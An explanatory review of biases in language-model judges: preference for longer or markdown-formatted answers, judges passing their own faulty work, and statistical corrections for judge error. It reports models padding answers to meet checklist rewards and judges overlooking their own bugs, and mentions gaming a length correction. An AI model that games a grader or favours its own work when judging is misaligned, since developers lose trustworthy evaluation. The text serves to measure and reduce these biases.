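With the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction worked unevenly. An older GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% without the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% with it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also moved a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by requesting different lengths. Some of the remaining variation may be fair, since a very concise answer can leave out useful information.

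The regression accounts only for an answer's length, so it cannot separate useful detail from padding. It also corrects only a chatbot's average score and leaves the judge's individual verdicts unchanged. A developer could try to exploit it by shortening the answers on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by limiting the size of φ.

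### Nine strategies and five judges

The widest comparison of remedies is Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study of that name. It tested nine strategies with five judges, all of them now old models. Six of the strategies were:

| Strategy | What the judge does | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | picks the better answer or a tie, with reasons | 1 |
| Position swap | judges both orders; a disagreement counts as a tie | 2 |
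| Repeated votes | votes three times at different randomness settings | 3 |
| Rubric | scores five criteria from 1 to 5 and names a winner | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | analyses the answers before naming a winner | 1 |
| Combined | uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning in both orders | 2 |

The other three were a vote among models from different families, a prompt with a reference answer, and a larger combination of methods. The rubric and combined strategies come closest to narrow questions. The rubric lists accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning as criteria. But the judge still compares two answers and names the winner separately, so no program adds up the criterion scores.

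Soumik measured bias on pairs of answers that were meant to deserve a tie. Each style pair presented the same content in markdown (with headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose. In each length pair, one answer expanded on the other without adding new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no overall preference.

| Judge | Markdown, baseline | Longer answer, baseline | Longer answer, step-by-step | Longer answer, combined |
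|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

Style bias was much larger than position bias, which was at most 0.04, but the position test was easy because it used identical answers. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the style pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The preference was strongest on technical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time in mathematics but scored only 0.25 and 0 in creative writing. Headings and lists may help readers of technical answers, so part of the preference could be fair.

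The judges differed in both the direction and size of their length preference. All five preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of 25 truncation pairs, so even Claude Sonnet 4 was not simply choosing the shorter text. The padding test is flawed because the "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Its scores therefore measure a preference for length more than for padding.

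The combined strategy increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. With only 50 pairs, the smaller changes may be due to chance. For GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning alone had almost the same effect, so the criteria may not be the cause. Reasoning alone reduced the markdown preference to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. With the combined strategy, their scores were 0.74 and 0.73, close to their starting values.

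A strategy can improve agreement with people without reducing these biases. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, three gains survived a correction for making 20 comparisons:

| Judge and strategy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 58.0% → 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 63.5% → 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 58.0% → 65.2% |

The third gain remains significant after the correction in a regression analysis but not in a simpler paired test, which may be why the paper reports three such gains in one place and two in another. The rubric alone changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was significant.

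The study's third benchmark was 200 of the 419 pairs in LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks appealing. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%. The rubric changed most judges' accuracy by less than two points but lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 58.5%. Position swapping lowered every judge's accuracy because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict the length results. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001, although it strongly preferred longer answers in Soumik's test. In ordinary pairs, differences in content may outweigh length, so that length decides only close cases. The correlations are also surprisingly small,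 because chance alone would typically produce values of about 0.02 even with all 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. They are therefore weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared.

### A scoring rule can reward length by itself

Suppose a question has ten required points. Answer A makes 6 claims, all true, and covers 6 of the points. Answer B makes 24 claims, of which 20 are true, and covers 9 points. A judge that makes no mistakes would produce these results:

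| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of required points | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 | B |
| Precision: share of claims that are true | 6/6 = 1.00 | 20/24 = 0.83 | A |
| Reject if any claim is false | pass | fail | A |

The three rules also give a writer different incentives to add text. Under coverage, another claim can raise the score but never lower it, so a writer loses nothing by guessing. Under precision, a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is higher than the answer's current precision, so a claim that is 90% likely to be true would raise B's expected score and lower A's. Under reject-if-any, every uncertain claim increases the chance of rejection. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with 6 claims passes 89% of the time and one with 24 claims passes 62% of the time.

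B scores higher on coverage because it contains more of the required information, not because of verbosity bias. Whether it is the better answer depends on how much harm its four false claims do. If a developer adds one point for each required item and subtracts one for each false claim, A wins 6 to 5. If the developer subtracts only half a point for each false claim, B wins 7 to 6. It is better to set this penalty openly than to let the choice of rule determine it.

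Training can strengthen the incentive to add text. In the medical training run that Mahmoud and colleagues judged with gpt-oss-120B, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model met 42.5% of the criteria that reward including something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of those that penalize errors or unwanted content. The largest gain was on criteria asking for safety disclaimers, where the share met rose from 26% to 60%. When the stronger judges rated the answers without the checklist, conciseness ratings fell by 2.9 points on a seven-point scale, more than ratings for any other quality.

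Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to make more claims, with a correlation of 0.44. For the criteria that penalize faults, the correlation was close to zero. This is consistent with the coverage rule encouraging longer answers, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused the extra length.

### Length under criteria and overall scores

The most direct test would have the same judge score original and padded answers, once with a checklist and once with a global rating. Such tests are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from comparing length with scores on ordinary answers, where longer answers may deserve higher scores.

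Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, did this for student essays. The table shows the correlation between word count and score:

| Essays | Type of score | Human graders | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | one overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | three traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | six traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The model and the human graders both gave scores that depended less on length when they graded separate traits. Compared with people, the model was less sensitive to length in overall scoring but more sensitive on ELLIPSE. The datasets have different essays and graders, so the type of score may not explain either pattern. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' ratings rose with length on each separate quality as well as overall, so asking about one quality at a time does not remove the association.

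*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) argues that detailed marking criteria prevent length bias. Six judge configurations, based on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet 5's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored almost the same, with 0.875 of full marks against Luna's 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, which often comes with length.

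That explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two families of writers. If Luna's shorter answers had better content, a bonus for length could have raised Sonnet 5's scores to Luna's level. Grading padded versions of the same answers would have distinguished between the two explanations. Lin also regraded some answers without the criteria but did not report whether length then mattered more.

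### Asking the judge about length

A different use of narrow questions is to ask the judge whether length influenced its verdict. Yin and colleagues tested this on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to maths problems. In the formatting test, the wrong answer had equations, headings and labels, while the correct one was plain text. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer with the standard prompt, with a warning about the bias, and after criticizing its own verdict:

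| Judge | Length: standard, warning, self-critique | Formatting: standard, warning, self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0%, 95.2%, 98.6% | 97.6%, 96.8%, 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.0%, 94.4%, 95.8% | 95.2%, 94.6%, 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4%, 75.4%, 91.6% | 91.2%, 90.8%, 95.6% |

Self-critique helped every judge, while warnings had almost no effect. The critique worked best when it named the bias. When asked only about "any systematic bias", Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 94.8% in the length test, barely above its accuracy with the standard prompt. The formatting results may overstate how well the method works. The wrong answer was always the formatted one, so a judge that overcorrected and always chose plain text would have scored 100%.

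The prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) includes the warning in its criteria. It tells the judge to give credit for extra content only if it is correct, relevant and not repetitive, and to ignore headings and polish. This standard is sensible, but the weak effect of warnings suggests that a developer should test whether the judge follows it.

Converting all answers to the same plain style before judging, as Soumik recommends, stops judges from rewarding formatting more reliably, because it removes features such as headings. The conversion should keep tables, equations and code blocks where they carry part of the answer.

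## Do narrow questions stop judges from favouring their own answers?

In the one study that compares the designs directly, judges favoured their own answers less with narrow questions than with pairwise comparison, but about as much as with a single overall score. Some bias remained even with yes/no criteria that a program can check.

Self-preference is the hardest of the three biases to measure, because a researcher cannot easily change who wrote an answer without changing the answer, and a strong model may correctly rate its own answers higher.

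### Separating bias from poor judgement

When the correct answers are known, researchers can solve part of the problem by counting only the cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. But a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one may just be guessing, since it has already failed to solve that question.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for this:

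1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace that answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference model's, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

Four earlier experiments were repeated with this control. On average, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often.

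The control can also reveal a bias that the simpler measure hides. The table shows Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval instructions, where a vote among three other models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
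| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, so they often chose their own worse answers without favouring themselves. The larger judges made this mistake less often, but a larger share of their mistakes came from favouring their own answers. The control replaced a judge's losing answers with other losing answers, which is imperfect because two answers can both lose to a third and still differ in quality. A 32B model's losing answers may be better than their replacements.

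Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

### A ratio of wrong passes

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference in judges that answer yes/no questions about single criteria. They looked only at criteria that an answer fails and counted how often the judge passes them anyway:

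$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes}}$$

If a judge passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with both has a ratio of 1. The comparison leaves out other models from the judge's own family, because the judge may favour them too.

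The ratio is not very informative for a judge that passes nearly everything. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as "no commas", Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of other models'. Its ratio was 1.03, and it could not have exceeded 1.04 because the rate for other models was already so high.

A ratio can also be based on very few cases. GPT-5's own answers failed only 32 criteria on IFEval, and as a judge it wrongly passed 7 of them, which gave it a ratio of 1.47 with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1 on IFEval, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

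### Four designs with the same criteria

The team compared its four designs on IFEval, using only the nine open-weight judges to save money. A pairwise comparison does not produce a verdict on each criterion, so for this test the team instead took pairs in which one answer met fewer criteria than the other and measured how often the judge still called the worse answer equal or better.

Judges showed by far the most self-preference in pairwise comparison, and about equal amounts when they judged criteria and when they gave one overall score. When Pombal and colleagues looked at verdicts on single criteria, judges showed slightly more bias with one criterion per call than with all the criteria in one call, but the difference is too small to decide between the two designs. They suggest that a judge with only one criterion to consider may find it easier to excuse a failure, but they did not test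 this.

All four designs, including the overall score, gave the judge the same checklist. The comparison therefore shows that splitting the verdict does not help much once the criteria are explicit. It did not include a vague request for a rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge more room to favour a familiar style.

### How GPT-5 reached a ratio of 20

The largest ratios came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each criterion was one hidden test, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it. The table shows six of the 12 judges:

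| Judge | Overall accuracy | Own failed tests passed | Unrelated models' failed tests passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it almost never passed other models' failures, which makes the denominator tiny. Llama 4 Maverick had a larger gap in percentage points than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a smaller ratio, because it often passed other models' failures as well as its own.

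GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own programs' 337 failures (38%), but it was still 97% accurate because the programs failed so few tests. If it made no other mistakes, this would raise its measured pass rate from 94% to about 96%. That change in the score is small, but missing 38% of failures is a serious problem for a developer who relies on GPT-5 to find bugs in its own code.

Some of the ratio reflects difficulty, because a strong programmer's bugs are harder to spot. For example, gpt-oss-120B was even more lenient with GPT-5's programs (a ratio of 9.0) than with its own (6.0). Both models are from the same family, so family preference could also contribute.

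To control for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. These estimates are rough because each comparison used only 200 to 250 tests. Also, when two programs fail the same test, the reason can be more obvious in one than in the other. A ratio between about 5 and 12 is still a better estimate of GPT-5's self-preference here than 20.

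### Medical answers

HealthBench tests medical chatbots on 5,000 conversations with about 48,600 criteria, many of them subjective. It has no program to check whether an answer meets a criterion, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria its own answers failed and 5.4% of those that unrelated models' answers failed, a ratio of 1.54. The Llama and Claude judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were somewhat stricter on their own answers.

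Including a judge's vote in the reference can hide that judge's bias. gpt-oss-120B, one of the five voters, had a ratio of 1.00. Removing its vote raised the ratio to 1.30.

After allowing for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B raised its own final score by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. Gemma 3 12B lowered its own by 2.1.

Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points, but not all of this is self-preference, since six other small or mid-sized judges also overrated them, by 3 to 5 points. But Gemma 3 4B also raised the scores of the two larger models in its family by 5.8 and 8.5 points and lowered GPT-5's by 12.5, which looks like a preference for its own family.

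GPT-5 led the reference ranking by eight points, so its bonus did not change its rank. The next few models were only one to three points apart, so a bonus of that size could easily reorder them.

Some criteria encouraged more self-preference than others. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to see which features increased a judge's leniency more for its own answers than for other models' answers:

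| Feature of the criterion | Extra increase in the odds of a lenient error on the judge's own answers |
|---|---|
| Communication theme | × 6.5 |
| Emergency referral theme | × 2.2 |
| Global health theme | × 2.1 |
| Complex responses theme | × 1.5 |
| Describes a fault instead of a merit | × 1.08 |

The figure for communication is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. HealthBench also labels each criterion by what it assesses, such as accuracy, completeness or following instructions, but self-preference did not clearly differ between these labels. These results therefore provide little evidence that criteria about accuracy protect against self-preference.

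### Rejecting other models' correct work

The ratio counts only faults that a judge overlooks. A judge can also favour itself by raising more false alarms about other models' answers. Pandit and colleagues report that on Hard2Verify, the benchmark of competition proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It therefore rejected GPT-5's correct steps about twice as often as its own.

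GPT-5 also tended to accept its own correct steps more readily, but its acceptance rate varied less between writers. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every correct step, whoever wrote it.

A gap like Gemini's could grow with the length of a proof if the judge rejects any proof in which it flags a step. If false alarms were independent from step to step, Gemini would pass 48% of its own sound ten-step proofs and 20% of GPT-5's. The real gap is probably much smaller, because Gemini passed far more of the sound proofs than it would have if its false alarms were independent.

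Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught the smallest share of errors in its own proofs. GPT-5 caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs too, so those errors may be harder to find, and the result is only weak evidence of self-preference. The difference in acceptance rates is weak evidence too, because the models wrote different proofs and GPT-5's correct steps may be harder to follow.

### Recognition, familiarity or the same mistake twice

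Researchers have proposed two main causes of self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested in the same year that judges favour any text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each next word (more exactly, each token) easy to predict:

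$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so the two explanations often lead to the same prediction.

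Pombal and colleagues tested both on the nine open-weight judges. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written a given answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it did not. On IFEval the two figures were close, at 1.16 and 1.09. On HealthBench they were 1.01 and 0.78, so judges did not favour even the answers they recognized. Recognition may not explain the higher ratio on LiveCodeBench either, since a judge might be more likely to claim a program as its own if the program looks correct to it.

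To test whether familiarity explains the bias, one comparison used only the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity does not explain all of the bias there. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a useful comparison.

A simpler explanation may be that a model misunderstands a problem in the same way when it writes an answer and when it judges that answer. It would then overlook its own faults more often than other models' faults, even without recognizing its text or finding it familiar. Comparing answers that fail the same question does not rule this out, because other models may have failed it for different reasons.

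A model might repeat its own mistakes when it acts as a judge. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an example in *We tried to automate Epoch*, from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. A model that doesn't see why the clutter is a problem would probably rate such a chart too highly, whichever model made it.

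The remedy depends on why a judge favours its own answers. Hiding the author's identity or rewriting the style could reduce a bias that comes from the judge recognising its own writing, but only a judge with different weaknesses would catch a mistake that the writer keeps making.

### What an authorship label does

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which of the ten models had made them 51% of the time.

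When the judges did not know who had made a selection, seven of the ten scored their own higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The team then adjusted for how good the selections were and how harshly each judge scored, and dropped two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time on each quality they rated. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Judges with opposite preferences can still produce an average near zero, and the team's other analysis found large differences between judges.

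The team then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when the label named the judge as its author, whether or not that was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with its ratings without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores by 0.28 points for selections labelled as its own and left the others almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 did the reverse, lowering scores by 0.34 points for selections labelled as another model's.

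Asking judges about separate qualities did not remove the effect, which was 0.53 points for originality and 0.29 for coherence. When judges rated research proposals on a 10-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Developers can create this bias by accident when a program asks a model to check "your previous answer", because that phrase labels the answer as the model's own. Starting a new conversation and presenting the answer as a text by an unnamed author is safer and takes no extra effort.

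### Panels of judges

Asking a judge to reason for longer does not seem to make it favour its own answers less. Pombal and colleagues ran GPT-5 on IFEval at low, medium and high reasoning effort and got ratios of 1.71, 1.48 and 1.60, all with wide margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 1.55 and 1.63. Roytburg and colleagues also found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

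A panel of judges from different families helps more, because each judge has only one vote on its own work. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges on LiveCodeBench. The table compares how each judge treated its own programs with how the panel treated the same programs:

| Whose programs | Ratio with the model as its own judge | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
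| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The panel was still four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 could not have caused this alone, since at least two other judges had to agree with it. The likely reason is that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, which would also explain why the panel caught more of Llama's and Gemma's. On IFEval, none of the panel's reductions was statistically significant.

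Panels also fail when their members make the same mistakes, as the nine-model panel described earlier did. On criteria that every model had failed, Pombal's five judges agreed more than chance would predict, so they were wrongly passing some of the same items. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval, but it could also remove the difficult criteria that distinguish good answers from mediocre ones.

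It is not clear how to choose the members of a panel. Pombal and colleagues say that accurate judges contribute most to a panel's benefit, but in their regressions, panels with more accurate members had higher average self-preference. The regressions used each member's self-preference ratio instead of the panel's, so they cannot show how well the vote corrects the bias.

A developer comparing a few models can avoid most of the problem by using a judge from a family that is not in the comparison. If every strong judge is also being compared, the developer can leave out each judge's scores for its own family. Each model is then scored by a slightly different set of judges, so the developer has to adjust the scores for how strict each judge is on average.

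## How can you test which judging design is better for a task?

Published comparisons cover only particular judges and texts, so a developer choosing between a global rating and narrow questions should try both on the answers the judge will grade. The test needs a few hundred answers labelled by experts. It also has to separate the effect of narrow questions from the effects of the more detailed instructions and extra computation that usually come with them. In *Judging judges*, for example, the software company DataRobot compared judge prompts on 807 hand-labelled answers. The most detailed prompt was the most accurate but used nearly four times as many tokens, so either the detail or the extra computation could explain the gain.

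### Setting up the comparison

1. Write down what makes an answer fail, including how to treat omissions and borderline cases.
2. Collect answers from the models that the judge will grade. The final test should include at least 100 faulty ones. Even then, a measured detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of nine points either way.
3. Have at least two experts label each answer as a whole, and then label its steps, claims or criteria. If they start with the parts, the overall verdict may become a mere sum of them.
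4. Use some of the answers to choose the prompts, the cut-offs and the rule for combining verdicts, and keep the rest for the final test.
5. Run every design with the same model, reasoning setting and source material. Record the tokens used and count the unusable replies.
6. Report the acceptance and detection rates separately, for whole answers and for their parts.

The labels on the parts show whether a judge rejected a faulty answer because of its real fault or because of a false alarm elsewhere.

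Five designs are enough to separate the main influences:

| Design | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Short global prompt | – | starting point |
| Global verdict with the full list of criteria in the prompt | short global prompt | more detailed instructions |
| One verdict per criterion, all in one call | global verdict with the full list | separate verdicts |
| One call per criterion | one verdict per criterion, all in one call | separate calls |
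| Global verdict with the full list, repeated until it uses as many tokens as the separate calls | one call per criterion | narrow questions at equal cost |

Zhang's comparison of claim lists and rubrics, which used similarly detailed prompts, is a good example to follow for the middle rows. The last row matters most to a developer with a fixed budget.

### Testing the difference

Both designs grade the same answers, so the informative cases are those on which they disagree. Suppose the final test has 200 faulty answers:

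| | Narrow questions catch it | Narrow questions miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Global verdict catches it | 118 | 17 |
| Global verdict misses it | 33 | 32 |

The detection rates are 67.5% for the global verdict and 75.5% for the narrow questions. If the designs were equally good, the 50 disagreements should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 33 would then happen by chance about 3% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 8%. Running McNemar's test on the correct answers shows whether the narrow questions also raise more false alarms.

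If several answers respond to the same question, their results are not independent, so the developer should resample whole questions at random many times and see how much the difference between the two designs varies (a cluster bootstrap).

Which design is better also depends on how rare failures are in use. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is faulty and a judge detects 84% of faulty answers. If it accepts 99% of good answers, only 8% of its flags are correct. Raising that acceptance rate to 99.9% increases the share of correct flags to 46%.

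*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The company softened its rubrics, chose a model for each of its 21 evaluators, and flagged a message only if it failed every repeated run. The share of correct flags rose to 49%.

MagicSchool used one synthetic dataset to measure how often the judges raised flags and another to check that they still caught egregious failures. The judges caught all the egregious failures, but this doesn't show how many subtle ones they missed.

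### Probing for the three biases

A few extra runs of each design can repeat the bias tests described earlier:

- **Position:** swap the answers or reorder the score options, with some unchanged repeats as a baseline.
- **Verbosity:** use padded answers, with truncated ones as a control.
- **Self-preference:** compare the judge's false passes on its own answers and on equally faulty answers by other models.

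*Judging the Judges* includes 375 pairs you can use for tests of this kind. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for testing judges.

### When the experts disagree

A judge can't be shown to be more accurate than the labels it is tested against. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.36, compared with 0.77 for a panel of three language models.

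The examiners' disagreement came from one of the three questions. On the other two, people and models had the same alpha, 0.75. On the third question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not cover that case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the other examiner gave them 1 or 2.

Of 26 language models, 22 graded in or near the majority's range and none consistently graded like the third examiner. Choosing the judge that best matches the average expert would therefore have favoured the majority's reading without anyone deciding that it was correct.

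*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the remaining annotators. A model that always gives the annotators' majority answer can also pass this test.

Experts should label independently before they discuss their disagreements. If a disagreement comes from a gap in the rules, someone has to decide the rule and add it to every judge's prompt. If reasonable experts still disagree, the developer should report those answers separately.

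### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

The acceptance and detection rates can also correct the scores that a judge gives to models. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *A* the judge's acceptance rate and *D* its detection rate. The judge passes most correct answers and some faulty ones, so the pass rate it reports is

$$p=\theta A+(1-\theta)(1-D)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+D-1}{A+D-1}$$

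Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language model judges. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct:

| Judge | Reported pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0.92, *D* = 0.68 | 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 68% | 0.36/0.60 = 60% |
| *A* = 0.86, *D* = 0.84 | 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 58% | 0.42/0.70 = 60% |

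Switching from the first judge to the second would lower the reported score by ten points, even though the model had not changed. The direction of the error depends on the true rate. The first judge overrates every model that is right less than 80% of the time, while the second overrates models below 53% and underrates those above.

The correction also makes the score less certain, because *A* and *D* are themselves estimates. Suppose the first judge grades 1,000 answers, and experts label another 200 chosen at random from the same model, of which 120 are correct. The standard formulas give these 95% margins of error:

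| Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate | ±3 points, around the wrong value |
| Expert labels alone | ±7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10 points |
| PPI++ | ±6 points |

In this case the correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and using the 200 expert labels. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, does better because it starts from the experts' pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

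$$\hat\theta=\text{expert rate}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the other answers}-\text{judge's rate on the labelled answers})$$

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the experts. Suppose the experts pass 58% of the labelled answers, while the judge passes 66% of the labelled answers and 68% of the unlabelled ones. If λ is 0.55, the estimate is 58 + 0.55 × (68 − 66) = 59.1%.

PPI++ in this form requires a random sample of the model's own answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the developer deliberately labels extra faulty answers, because it uses *A* and *D* separately. With this correction, the developer can also reuse the same labels for several models if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

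Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval's full width below 10 points, but the corrected pass rate there is 0, so the interval is cut off on one side. With the first judge and a true pass rate of 60%, reaching that width would take about 520 labels, split evenly between correct and faulty answers, even if the judge graded unlimited answers.

### When the correction fails

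The formula becomes unstable when *A* + *D* is close to 1, because its denominator, called Youden's *J*, is then close to 0. The difference the judge reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by *J*. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. At *A* = 0.96 and *D* = 0.25, *J* is 0.21, so a 20-point difference between two models would appear as about 4 points.

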